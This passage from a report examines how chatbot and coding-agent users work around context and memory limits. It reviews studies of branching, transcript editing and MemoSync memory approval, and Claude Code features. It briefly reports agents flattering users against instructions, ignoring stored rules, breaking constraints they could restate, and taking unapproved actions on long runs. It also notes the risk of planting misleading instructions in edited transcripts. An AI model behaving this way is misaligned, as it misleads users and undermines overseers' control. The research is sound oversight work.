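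At least one participant never used the canvas and kept scrolling through the chat "due to force of habits". That participant had created branches and praised the quick overview the program gave, so praise in an interview is weak evidence that someone used a particular feature.

Another participant said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." A branch contains everything up to the point where it began, but nothing that happens later in the main thread. Several people were unsure about this, although the program worked correctly. This could cause mistakes, because a user who thinks a later decision has reached the branch won't repeat it there. Participants also couldn't merge branches, so anyone who liked parts of two versions had to combine them by hand.

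Participants gave CanvasConvo an average usability score of 78.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark, and 96% found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation. They didn't rate their usual chat program on the same questions, and nobody scored the quality of their work. The nearest evidence on quality is the automated test in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*. The average improvement in that test was small, but it reached 13.2% in complex cases where the side topic was far from the main task. The system tested there also lets users copy chosen messages from a branch back into the main conversation, which CanvasConvo's users couldn't do.

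### Rewriting the conversation

A branch leaves the old text in place, whereas Mutable Transcripts replaces it. The user switches on "Edit History" and types an instruction, such as "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland". A model receives the whole transcript *T* and the edit instruction *e*, and writes a new transcript:

*T*′ = *f*(*T*, *e*)

Both the user's questions and the assistant's answers can change. The new version replaces the old one on the screen, and the model uses the new version in later turns.

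Barry and Hines had 17 people complete three short scripted tasks twice, once with ordinary corrections and once with edits. Ten people started with ordinary corrections and seven with edits. One task was the GDP conversation described earlier, in which the user corrects Ireland to Iceland and 2021 to 2022. The table shows a sample conversation for each task.

| Task | Tokens with ordinary corrections | Obsolete tokens | Tokens after edits |
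|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the country and year | 422 | 236 (56%) | 169 |
| Add a constraint late in the conversation | 608 | 353 (58%) | 479 |
| Remove a topic that is no longer relevant | 712 | 655 (92%) | 66 |

The percentages are striking, but the conversations were so short that the space saved hardly matters. Even the longest would fill less than 0.4% of a 200,000-token window. The study didn't test whether the obsolete text would have misled the model later, which is more important. It also didn't check whether the rewritten answers were correct, although the model had to supply new figures for Iceland while editing.

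After each task, participants rated both versions from 1 to 7. They found the edited conversation cleaner, its current assumptions clearer and the corrections easier to make. They were also more confident that the chatbot would follow the changes, and said they would be less likely to start a new chat. All five differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), and the editing version scored better whichever version people tried first.

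The lower intention to restart is encouraging, but participants only had to imagine continuing the conversation. The script also put ordinary chat at a disadvantage by making people send follow-up corrections. They couldn't edit their original question or type "What was Iceland's GDP in 2022?" into a new chat, which would have been about as easy. Barry and Hines didn't compare their prototype with the branching that ChatGPT and Claude offer.

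The statistics make the results look more certain than they are. The tests treated each person's three tasks as separate pairs, giving 51 pairs from 17 people. But someone who dislikes clutter will probably prefer edits in all three tasks. If *ρ* is the correlation between one person's preferences on different tasks, the 51 pairs contain about as much information as

51 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent pairs. That is about 26 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 17 if everyone's preference was the same on every task. In the second case, a result of exactly *p* = 0.001 would weaken to about 0.06. The preference is probably real, since it appeared on every question and in both orders, but it needs a larger test.

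### A clean history or a faithful record

Fifteen of the 17 participants said they would likely use "Edit History" in a real chatbot. But several worried about losing the original conversation, which might contain something useful. Some wanted to compare versions or restore an earlier one, and a few thought exploratory conversations were better left as they were.

The conflict arises because the transcript is both the model's input and the user's record of what happened. Obsolete text can mislead the model, but the user may need it to explain why last week's email contained a figure for Ireland. In the invented grant application, Ines returned to her old chat for a paragraph on the library's history. If she had asked a model to remove everything about the extension, that paragraph might have disappeared too. The edited conversation might also have suggested that she had planned to refurbish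 the reading room from the start, and she couldn't have used it to show the trustees when the plan changed.

Branching preserves the record, but the user must track which branch is current. A program could avoid much of the conflict by storing the original and sending the model an edited copy. The system in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* never alters its saved checkpoints, so a user can return to the exact text. Barry and Hines suggest previews, an undo function and version histories, but didn't test them. They also warn that someone could insert misleading instructions into earlier messages, and that editable transcripts may be unsuitable for legal records and audits.

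### Memory the developer approves

MemoSync keeps rules and facts as separate items outside the conversation. Each applies to one session, one project or all of a developer's work. The developer can control them at four points:

1. **Approve.** Before the agent starts, the program proposes new items, suggests relevant ones from other projects and points out conflicts. It saves only the changes that the developer accepts.
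2. **Select.** The program lists the items it plans to give the agent for this turn and how it expects the agent to use them. The developer can add or remove items before pressing Start.
3. **Stop.** The agent cites an item when it acts on it. If the citation or the action looks wrong, the developer can stop the agent and correct it.
4. **Audit.** A separate copy of the conversation reviews the work and reports whether each item changed what the agent did, was violated, didn't apply or had no visible effect.

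Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented online shop that stores prices in whole cents. The agent records a $12.50 order as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the audit reports a violation. The developer requires the rule in the next turn.

An audit is more useful than a repeat-back check because it compares the rules with the agent's work, but it still depends on a model's judgement. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of six agent memory systems, tests how completely and accurately agents describe their memories when asked. It recommends that people view and manage stored memories directly rather than rely on the agent's description.

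### The test with 132 people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 136 people who had used AI coding assistants. They excluded four who failed attention checks or didn't complete every session properly, which left 132, with 44 in each of three groups. The first group used MemoSync. The second had a memory that the agent updated automatically. Participants in this group could read a summary and ask for changes, but couldn't edit individual entries. The third had a static memory file, similar to CLAUDE.md, that both participants and the agent could edit.

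All participants used Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash to build parts of an apartment-rental website and a car-rental website. Each person completed four sessions, and the whole study typically took a little over two hours. Another model scored the websites out of 30, using tests from an existing benchmark.

| Measure | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Static file | Effect size against automatic | Effect size against static |
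|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Memory alignment (content) | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Monitoring accuracy (content) | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Memory alignment measures how closely the stored items matched what participants wanted stored, and monitoring accuracy measures how well participants judged what the agent remembered. The effect size compares a randomly chosen MemoSync user with a randomly chosen person from another group:

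*r* = P(the MemoSync user scores higher) − P(the MemoSync user scores lower)

On task performance, MemoSync users scored 3.6 points higher out of 30 than people with automatic memory and 2.6 points higher than people with the static file. The *r* of 0.68 for the first comparison means that a randomly chosen MemoSync user would outscore a randomly chosen person with automatic memory about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Against someone with the static file, the MemoSync user would score higher about 75% of the time.

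They also did much more to manage the agent's memory. On average, they inspected it 70 times, compared with seven and nine times in the other groups, and approved, edited or otherwise controlled items 25 times, compared with less than once. Much of this activity came from the design, which presented proposals for users to decide on. Yet the groups didn't differ detectably in reported workload (*ε*² < 0.01 for both monitoring and control), usability ratings or time on the tasks. A further test ruled out workload differences larger than half a standard deviation.

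### How much of the gain came from memory

The agent scored about 50% when it did the tasks without a developer or any memory. Participants using automatic memory or the static file therefore scored little or no higher than the agent alone, while MemoSync users scored about ten percentage points higher. This comparison is rough because participants had to describe the requirements in their own words and could send many messages, while the agent alone had a single attempt.

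MemoSync users were already ahead in the first session, so memory carried between sessions can't explain that part of their advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program helped by capturing and selecting relevant requirements from the first turn. Reviewing the proposals may also have made participants think more carefully about what they wanted. Extra computing probably doesn't explain the advantage, since MemoSync used 30% fewer tokens than automatic memory and 19% fewer than the static file, even counting its extra reviews and audits.

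The last session's results are more consistent with a benefit from accumulated memory. Relative to the average for each task, MemoSync users improved by 3.8 percentage points from the previous session, while users with automatic memory declined by 9.3. Users with the static file declined by 5.9, but the difference between them and the MemoSync group wasn't statistically significant. The trial compared complete systems, so it can't show whether the approvals, the selection or the audits contributed most to the results.

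The two memory measures are less convincing than the task scores. The questionnaire displayed every stored item and asked how completely the agent remembered it. Every item was fully stored, so the correct answer was always 5 out of 5, and a person who trusted the program could score perfectly. The alignment question also covered only stored items, so a rule the program had failed to save couldn't lower the score. MemoSync users had approved the items themselves, which made them likely to agree with the wording.

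Zhang and colleagues' main measures are stricter versions of these two, which also require the participant and the system to agree on where an item applies. On these, MemoSync did significantly better than the static file (effect sizes of 0.39 for alignment and 0.40 for monitoring), but not significantly better than automatic memory. The two websites used the same tools and had similar features, so rules from one rarely caused trouble in the other. MemoSync's approach to scope might help more when projects differ more, but it would also have more chances to transfer the wrong rule.

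Participants also rated how much each item had influenced the finished website on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with a model's. MemoSync users differed from the model by 0.19 points on average, compared with 0.42 for automatic memory and 0.38 for the static file (effect sizes of 0.52 and 0.56). This is better evidence that MemoSync users understood what the agent had done, because it compares their beliefs with the code.

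### A week on real projects

Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They had to use it for at least two hours in total, and received $50 and free access to AI models. Three mostly inspected what the agent planned to use or had done, five mostly changed items or chose them for the next run, and one did both.

One developer wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that the audit had caught the agent ignoring a rule. With their previous tools, they said, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation." Another stopped the agent as soon as it cited the wrong item. A third had a notes file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full, and found it easier to judge proposals as they came up.

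Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches later in their logs. Some said they had become more confident in it, but their later tasks may also have needed less supervision. Greater confidence isn't always good, because people who rely on automated checks tend to miss problems that the checks don't report. The study didn't measure how many violations the audits missed.

Four developers also wanted fewer approval steps. Two didn't want to confirm the memory selection for simple instructions. Another wanted the program to save a preference about naming style as soon as they stated it, and the fourth wanted it to fix errors the audit found without asking. In the earlier interviews, all 12 developers had wanted the agent to ask before saving anything. Those were different people, but developers may like the idea of approving every item more than they like doing it every day.

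### Better results or better impressions

| | CanvasConvo | Mutable Transcripts | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can see | The whole conversation and its branches | The current text that the model receives | Stored items, the selection for each turn and an audit |
| What remains hard to see | What each branch includes | What the rewrite removed | What the selection or audit missed |
| Work it adds | Creating branches, switching views and combining results | Giving edit instructions and checking the rewrite | Approving items, adjusting selections and reading audits |
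| Effect on results | Not measured | Not measured | Higher task scores |
| Users' impressions | Good ratings, without a comparison | Better ratings than ordinary corrections | No detectable difference in workload or usability |

MemoSync users produced better websites than the other groups but didn't find their tool easier to use. Ratings of ease are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the work, and the good ratings for CanvasConvo and Mutable Transcripts don't show whether those tools improve results.

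There is also little evidence that people gave up their workarounds. One developer said MemoSync's record had replaced part of the progress tracking they used to do by hand, and another had less need to repeat requirements across projects. But none of the three studies measured whether people opened fewer new chats or kept fewer outside notes once they had the new tool.

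## Which practices products have turned into features

Most of these user workarounds now exist as built-in features. Claude Code's history is the easiest to trace because Anthropic publishes dated release notes for it. ChatGPT, Claude's chat app and Gemini have some of the same features, usually with fewer controls. The table shows what was available in late 2026.

| Practice | Feature | What the feature does automatically | What the user still does by hand |
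|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Clearing or rewinding a session (Claude Code); editing an earlier message (ChatGPT, Claude) | Saves a point to return to at every message | Decides when to go back; undoes some file changes separately |
| Handoff | Compaction (Claude Code, Pi, Claude's chat app) | Summarises older messages when space runs short | Says what to keep and checks the summary; requests a handoff for a new session |
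| Restating | Custom instructions (ChatGPT); rules files and hooks (coding agents) | Supplies the same instructions in every session or at a set moment | Writes the rules, removes old ones and checks the work |
| Splitting work across sessions | Projects (ChatGPT, Claude); branches and subagents (coding agents) | Keeps side work out of the main conversation | Decides what to separate and checks what each part was told |
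| Notes outside the chat | Saved memory (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Code, Codex); pinned chats | Saves facts and supplies them in later sessions; pins keep a chat easy to find | Finds and deletes outdated entries; keeps reliable records elsewhere |
| Repeat-back check | Lists of loaded files and saved memories | Shows what the program has loaded or stored | Checks whether the AI followed it |

### Clearing and rewinding

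Some WildChat users typed "clear" to a chatbot that had no such command. In Claude Code, `/clear` starts an empty conversation but keeps the project's rules file and saved memory. The old conversation stays on disk, and the user can reopen it with `/resume`. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked these details against the official documentation on November 12. Since June 2026, users have also been able to return to a cleared conversation from the rewind menu, according to Anthropic's (2026) digest of new features.

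Rewinding is a smaller kind of restart. Claude Fast, a site that tracks Claude Code's releases, dates the `/rewind` command to September 29, 2025. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message the user sends. Pressing Escape twice opens a list of those messages, where the user can pick one and restore the conversation, the files or both. Unlike a follow-up correction, restoring the conversation removes the mistake from the text the model receives. *Claude Code Memory*, a user's guide, recommends rewinding over "stacking correction prompts in a polluted context".

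The files are harder to restore than the conversation. Anthropic warns that rewinding reverses only changes made with Claude's editing tools. It doesn't reverse changes made by commands, or most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that work on a separate task. If Claude ran a command that deleted a file and the user rewinds past that point, the file may still be missing and the model may have no record of deleting it. Programmers can recover the file if they had already saved it in version control.

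### When compaction runs

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists automatic compaction among the changes released by April 2, 2025, with the description "infinite conversation length". Claude Code compacts a session when its context window is nearly full. Pi works similarly. Earendil explains that it checks the length after each turn and can also compact mid-turn if the model rejects a request as too long. In both programs, the user can compact earlier by typing `/compact`.

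Claude Code also compacts idle sessions by default. If a conversation has reached 200,000 tokens and the user leaves it for about an hour, the program summarises it and sends the model the summary instead of the full conversation with the user's next message. This happens only if the computer stays awake and the provider has been caching the conversation for an hour at a time. Anthropic extended the feature to its desktop app and the VS Code editor on October 30, 2026.

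The timing depends on when the cache expires. After that, a summary costs less to process than the full conversation, but a lunch break is not necessarily a good point in the work to discard detail. Suppose a developer discusses three designs, rejects two, and goes to lunch. When the developer returns, the model may have only a summary of that discussion, even though the full conversation would fill just a fifth of a million-token window.

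A program can also miscalculate how full the window is. In April 2026, NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* recorded a fix for Claude Opus 4.7 sessions that had been compacting too early. The program had based its calculation on a window of 200,000 tokens instead of the model's actual one million. The `/context` command, which shows users how full the window is, had the same error and displayed an inflated percentage, so the early compaction would have looked necessary to anyone who checked.

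### What users can see and steer

When Claude Code compacts a session while idle, it prints a line beginning "Compacted while idle". Its `/context` command breaks down what occupies the context window and lists the instruction and memory files it loaded. Pi stores the summary as plain text in the session, so users can read it and continue with a different model. Soldani recommends reading the summary for important tasks.

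After compaction, Claude Code restores some material without relying on the summary. It reloads the project's main rules file and its saved memory from disk. According to Anthropic, it also rereads up to five of the files Claude had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If one of them is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location. Rules that apply to one part of a project do not return until Claude next works on a file they cover. A rule the user typed into the chat remains in the context only if the summary includes it.

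For more control, users can add a focus to the command, such as `/compact focus on the auth bug fix`. Anthropic contrasts this with the automatic pass, which "guesses" what is important. Since May 2026, users have also been able to use the rewind menu to summarise everything up to a chosen message and leave the rest intact. This helps when someone has finished a long investigation but wants to keep the current discussion. Since April 2026, programmers have been able to write a script that blocks compaction.

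These controls have already led to new workarounds. *Claude Code Memory* advises users to compact a long session themselves before a break, with instructions about what to keep, rather than leave it to automatic compaction. Soldani recommends saving a handoff before using `/clear` and provides a prompt for one that covers the objective, approved decisions, open issues and next step. Claude Code automates summaries within a session, but people still arrange these handoffs themselves.

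### Standing instructions

OpenAI introduced custom instructions in ChatGPT in July 2023, which let users enter preferences once for every new chat. Google followed in August 2024 with Gems, versions of Gemini with their own standing instructions. Coding agents use rules files for the same purpose. Claude Code's documentation describes its file as the place for what "you'd otherwise re-explain". Anthropic suggests adding a rule when Claude makes a mistake for the second time, or when users notice that they are restating a correction from the previous session.

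Saving a rule has also become easier. By April 2025, users could start a message with "#" to save it as a rule. Today they can ask Claude to add the rule to the file. The `/init` command writes a first version of the file. A newer command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, looks for instructions that contradict each other, were written for older models, or mention files that no longer exist. It proposes changes but makes none until the user agrees.

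Claude Code can repeat rules during a session through hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set moments. Anthropic released hooks on June 30, 2025, and thanked users for their input on a public feature request, which is unusually direct evidence that users influenced a feature. Three weeks later, hooks became able to add text to the model's context whenever the user sends a message. A programmer can use this to repeat a reminder with every message without retyping it, but someone has to write the hook and notice when the reminder is out of date. Hooks can also block an action, which repeating a rule cannot do.

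### How AGENTS.md became a shared standard

Rules files began as separate conventions. Cursor had `.cursorrules`, Claude Code had CLAUDE.md, and Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had GEMINI.md. According to *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026), Codex was using AGENTS.md in May 2025, and the format was published as a specification for any tool in August 2025. Cursor has since dropped its own file in favour of AGENTS.md, and GitHub Copilot can read AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md.

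Claude Code was slower to adopt the AGENTS.md standard, so people who used it alongside another agent needed a way to avoid keeping two copies of the same rules. Some made CLAUDE.md a link to AGENTS.md. Others added a sentence to CLAUDE.md telling Claude to read AGENTS.md, which worked only if Claude opened the file. Some used a hook to print AGENTS.md at the start of each session. The simplest method was to add the line `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.md, which imports the whole file. Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's documentation recommending this in October 2025.

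In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation still stated that "Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md", according to The Prompt Shelf's *Does Claude Code Support AGENTS.md?* (2026). Since version 2.1.277, released between mid-September and mid-November 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md automatically if a project has no CLAUDE.md. The documentation now has instructions for removing each of the earlier workarounds.

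The dates only partly support describing this as a user habit that became a feature and then a standard. Users certainly repeated their rules, and many may have kept them in a document to paste. But the special files worked only because a tool's makers had chosen a filename and programmed the tool to load it. Different makers chose different names, which led to duplicate files. Linking and importing came closer to being user practices, but Anthropic was recommending the import a year before it made importing unnecessary for most projects. We don't know whether users or Anthropic thought of importing first.

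Features also spread from one company to another. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and compared eight of them with versions from three months earlier. In those three months, Codex copied Claude Code's exact hook names and added a tool for importing Claude Code's sessions and settings. A product may therefore add a feature because a competitor has it, rather than because its own users had developed workarounds.

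The standard does more to settle the file's name than how tools read it. If a developer adds a private file, CLAUDE.local.md, to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer unless they change a setting. Codex limits the instruction files it combines to 32 KiB in total, or roughly 5,000 English words. According to Augment Code, a software vendor, Codex stops adding files at that limit, so the rules for the most specific part of a large project are the most likely to be left out. Claude Code loads main rules files of up to 4 MiB in full. So even when a team shares one set of rules, two agents can be working from different parts of it.

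### Projects, branches and subagents

Chat apps let users separate their work into projects, whose chats share files and instructions. Anthropic added projects to Claude in June 2024, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT that December. Projects reduce how much background people have to paste into each new chat. The user still has to update the shared instructions when a decision in one chat affects the others.

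Coding agents can also divide the work themselves. Claude Code has let users define their own subagents since July 24, 2025. A subagent typically receives one task and its own context window. If the task is to read 30 files to find the cause of a bug, the contents of those files stay in the subagent's window, and only its summary goes back to the main conversation. The user gets the benefit of a separate session without copying anything, but the main agent writes the instructions instead of the user.

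Subagents no longer have to start with a separate context. In August 2026, Anthropic turned on a mode in which Claude can give a side task to a subagent that inherits the full conversation. This gives the subagent the background, but also passes on any context pollution. Soldani warns that a subagent created casually may inherit the conversation it was supposed to review independently, so someone who wants a second opinion needs to know whether the subagent has seen that conversation.

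Users can try out an alternative with `/branch`, which copies the conversation and switches them to the copy, leaving the original unchanged. The command was called `/fork` until March 2026, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.77*. In July, `/fork` became a different command, which copies the conversation into a separate session that runs in the background. Neither command copies the project's files, so two sessions that edit the same file can still interfere with each other.

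Since August 2026, Claude Code sessions on macOS and Linux have also been able to message each other. Anthropic's example is passing on a decision "instead of you re-explaining it". This addresses a problem with splitting work across sessions, but the user now has to check whether the right decision reached the right session.

### Saved memory

OpenAI began testing saved memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Claude Code has a similar feature called auto memory, which is on by default for sessions on the user's own computer. Claude saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find information. It is supposed to leave out anything it could learn from the code or the rules file.

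Claude Code's memory notes are ordinary text files that users can open, edit or delete. At the start of each session, the program loads up to 200 lines or 25 KB of an index, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the detailed notes as needed. The notes stay on one computer. Claude Code normally deletes old transcripts after about 30 days but keeps the notes, so a user may no longer have the conversation that explains where a note came from.

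Soldani points out that Claude uses auto memory entries without any review, and Claude may turn a remark about one situation into a general preference. Soldani therefore recommends treating auto memory as a convenience and keeping decisions and deadlines in reviewed files.

Chat apps can also bring up old memories where they don't belong. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes asking a chatbot to simulate some investments for fun. Nearly six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot reported how much an imaginary stock had gained. In another case, Gemini put a fictional country from an old writing project into a new project. These are one journalist's experiences, but they show why a new chat is a less complete restart than it used to be.

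Grush recommends using an incognito mode for casual questions, so that the chatbot doesn't save them, and regularly cleaning up what it has saved. ChatGPT lists its memories, and users can delete them one by one. Gemini has largely replaced its list with an activity log, which makes cleaning up harder. Telling a chatbot that a preference has changed may not be enough, because it can save the new preference and keep the old one.

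Companies can also reduce the problem by limiting where a memory applies. Anthropic did this in September 2026 for Claude Tag, its assistant for the workplace chat program Slack. Each public channel now has its own notes, and Claude no longer recalls in one channel what it saved in another.

Anthropic has partly withdrawn one such feature. Claude Code gained a to-do list in April 2025 to help Claude "stay on track", but since September 10, 2026, it has offered the list by default only to older models. Anthropic's release notes give no reason. Better models may need the list less, just as Steinberger stopped restarting for each task once GPT-5.2 arrived.

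### Common and uncommon designs

Products offer many more of these features than most projects use. Galster and colleagues examined 32,564 established software projects on GitHub and found configuration files for AI coding tools in 2,853 of them, just under 9%. Of these projects, 17.3% had an AGENTS.md file but no configuration for any particular tool. Rules files were the most common mechanism and often the only one. Few projects defined subagents or skills (written procedures that an agent loads when needed), and most of those that did had only one or two.

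These figures measure only what teams share. Programmers can also keep personal rules and subagents in their home folders, and an agent can use built-in subagents without any file in the project. Many of the other 91% of projects may not have used AI tools at all. Still, a feature that requires someone to write and share a configuration file evidently reaches far fewer projects than one that is on by default.

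Loading instruction files is standard among the agents, and Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven support skills. Memory and compaction vary much more. Codex maintains its own memory across sessions, while mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, has no compaction and sends the whole history with every request. Aider has no subagents by design.

Mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show that the larger programs' features are useless. The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when a user changes their mind days into a project, when rules files, memory and a way to return to an earlier version should matter most.

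### Who gains from automation

Automatic features are most valuable to people who would otherwise do nothing. Without compaction, a conversation that outgrows the context window has to stop or lose its oldest messages. An automatic summary lets someone who has never heard of a context window keep working, and they probably wouldn't have written a better one. Even experienced users neglect this work, as the developers in the MemoSync interviews did.

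The same defaults can make things worse for people who already manage their context carefully. Idle compaction can remove details that a user kept a conversation open to preserve, and saved memory can bring an old assumption into a conversation that a user started to get away from it. Users can turn off both features in Claude Code, but only if they know the features exist.

There is still little evidence on how much automation helps beginners. In the closest test, the MemoSync trial, people whose agent updated its memory automatically scored no higher than people with a file they could edit. But the trial was short, and all the participants had used AI coding assistants before. A fairer test would follow newcomers for several weeks, long enough for them to fill a context window and forget what they had told the AI at the start.

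## What the workarounds show about missing oversight

A workaround can suggest that users can't see or control something in the AI's work, but they may have other reasons for it. Workplace researchers have faced this problem for decades.

### Why people work around systems

In 1986, Gasser defined a workaround as "intentionally using computing in ways for which it was not designed", or avoiding the computer and doing the work another way. Keeping decisions in a Word document fits that definition, but opening a new chat hardly does, because the new chat button is designed for that. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, drew on more than 300 articles to define workarounds more broadly, so that restarts count along with any other purposeful change to a way of working that gets round a perceived obstacle.

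The obstacle may exist only in the user's mind. In one of Alter's examples, a worker assumed that the system had no place for credit card details and typed them into a field meant for a statistical code. Even when the obstacle is real, the workaround may not reveal what it is. Hospitals use barcode scanners to make sure each patient gets the right drug. One study that Alter cites found 15 types of workaround, such as sticking patients' barcodes on doorjambs, and 31 types of cause, including smudged labels and failing batteries. Someone who saw only the barcode on the doorjamb couldn't tell whether the hospital needed a better printer or a better scanner.

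Generalising from this research is also risky. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, which casts doubt on some of the theory.

A habit is evidence of a need only if people who have the need do it more often than people who don't:

strength of evidence = P(habit | need) / P(habit | no need)

A rare habit can be better evidence of a worry than a common one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of users who worry about what the model is working from open new chats, and so do 40% of users without that worry. The ratio is 1.25, so opening a new chat is very weak evidence of the worry. If 30% of the worried users ask the AI to list its rules, and only 3% of the others do, the ratio is 10, so asking is much stronger evidence.

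### Other reasons for the same habits

Some people restart because the page is slow. In *Large context windows slow down the whole studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Google AI Studio complain that long conversations make the whole interface lag. One user downloads the saved conversation, edits it, saves it as a text file and uploads it to a new chat. In a log, this would look like a restart with a handoff, but the user only wanted a responsive page. The user says the file "contains all the context", so old mistakes probably carry over too. Someone trying to escape those mistakes would cut the text down, as Ines did with her summary. The text people bring into the new chat is better evidence of their motive than the restart itself.

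People may also restart to save money. A short chat costs less and uses up a usage limit more slowly, so a developer who pays by the token might restart even if the agent had never broken a rule. Others prefer a separate chat for each topic. It's unclear how many restarts these motives explain, because the logs don't record reasons.

Habits such as restarting can also continue after the problem that caused them is gone. Alter describes factory operators who grew so used to a temporary manual procedure that they stopped engineers from removing it.

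Workarounds based on mistaken beliefs are harder to classify. The WildChat users who typed "clear" wanted a fresh conversation, which every chat program offers, so their habit is poor evidence that the function was missing. But nothing on the screen showed that the model was still receiving the old text. Their mistake is some evidence that users need to see what the model receives.

These explanations weaken the case most where it rests on restarts and split sessions. They do little to explain why people ask an AI to recite its rules or call them "Captain", since neither habit speeds up the page or lowers the bill.

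### Monitoring and control

The psychologists Nelson and Narens described thinking as having two levels. One does the basic work, such as reading or remembering, and the other supervises it. Monitoring gives the supervising level information about how the work is going, and control changes what happens next. A student monitors by noticing that they haven't understood a page, and exercises control by rereading it.

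*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to people who use AI. It compares the user to a manager who delegates to a team. The manager has to decide whether to delegate at all, know what they want, divide it into tasks, judge the results and change the plan when it isn't working. This requires people to monitor their own thinking, including how far to trust their own judgement of an answer. The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and doesn't measure how much extra effort AI causes.

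Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to a coding agent's memory. When a person remembers something, both levels are in the same head, but when a developer works with an agent, the developer decides what should be remembered and the agent stores and retrieves it. The developer's beliefs about the memory can then become wrong without any sign.

Many workarounds, such as keeping notes to find a good paragraph again, mainly help users remember things. Only workarounds directed at the AI's part of the work are evidence about oversight.

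### Five candidate needs

| What users may need | Habit that points to it | Type | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see which instructions are in force | Repeat-back check | Monitoring | Strong |
| To know what has been dropped | Writing a handoff instead of relying on compaction | Monitoring | Moderate |
| To check compliance without relying on the AI's word | Marker rule | Monitoring | Moderate |
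| To stop or correct a run before it does harm | Telling the agent to stop and ask | Control | Weak for a stop button, moderate for a warning |
| To keep a record of decisions | Notes outside the chat | Both | Strong for a record, weak for oversight as the motive |

The case for showing which instructions are in force is the strongest, because users have few other reasons to run a repeat-back check. The developers in the MemoSync interviews who ran one could already open the agent's stored memory. They still asked the agent to repeat its instructions because the stored memory doesn't show what the agent has selected for the current turn. Some products now list the loaded files, but that meets only part of this need.

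Most handoffs are weak evidence that users want to know what has been dropped, because a new session starts empty and the user has to put something in it. Handoffs are better evidence when users could let the program compact the conversation but write their own summary because they can inspect it. The developer behind slhck.info gave that reason, but this is one person. The compaction experiments are stronger evidence that users need to know what was dropped, because they show that summaries often omit rules. Asking the model to repeat its rules back helps only if the user has their own list to compare, since the model can't report that a rule is missing if it no longer receives it.

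The marker rule gives users evidence from the AI's behaviour rather than from its description of itself. Probably few people use it, and some may just enjoy being called "Captain", so its use doesn't show how widespread the need is. Breaches of many important rules are also harder to notice than a missing name.

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, show how much a user can miss. They examined all 17,930 turns from two studies in which a GPT-4o agent helped people think about their careers. The agent generally kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the length of replies. But it praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, and almost never challenged them gently, as it was supposed to. The researchers found this by having people code a sample of turns, then checking language models against those codes before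 using the models to code the rest. A user can't tell from a single reply that the agent has failed to challenge them all week, even though they can see that the reply is short. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but a missing challenge is still hard to notice.

When developers write "only analyze; do not modify the code", they are trying to prevent harm before it happens. They often lack a timely warning rather than a way to stop the agent, since coding agents already let users interrupt them. In the MemoSync interviews, developers caught an agent using the wrong memory during a run only when the agent happened to mention it in its reply.

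OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model that the company was testing internally on long tasks. Checking each action separately wasn't enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI made the model's actions easier to inspect and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. If OpenAI's own staff needed this help, other people who leave agents running for hours probably do too.

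Plenty of evidence shows that people want a record of decisions, but many keep one to find things or refresh their memory. The record becomes a form of oversight when they use it to check the AI's work, as some developers do when they ask for finished code to be compared with written requirements. A record kept for convenience can still be used this way later, so people's motives may matter less for records than for restarts.

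### What a repeat-back check can tell

A repeat-back check tests whether the model can recite a rule, but the user usually wants to know whether it will follow the rule. Zhu and Yuan found that models often broke rules they could still state. Kruthof found the same pattern in a task closer to ordinary writing (*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, 2026).

Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. The models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns, while a scripted user sent requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, yet many final proposals departed from at least one constraint the model had just restated. As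 judged by Claude Opus 4.6, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4 runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B runs.

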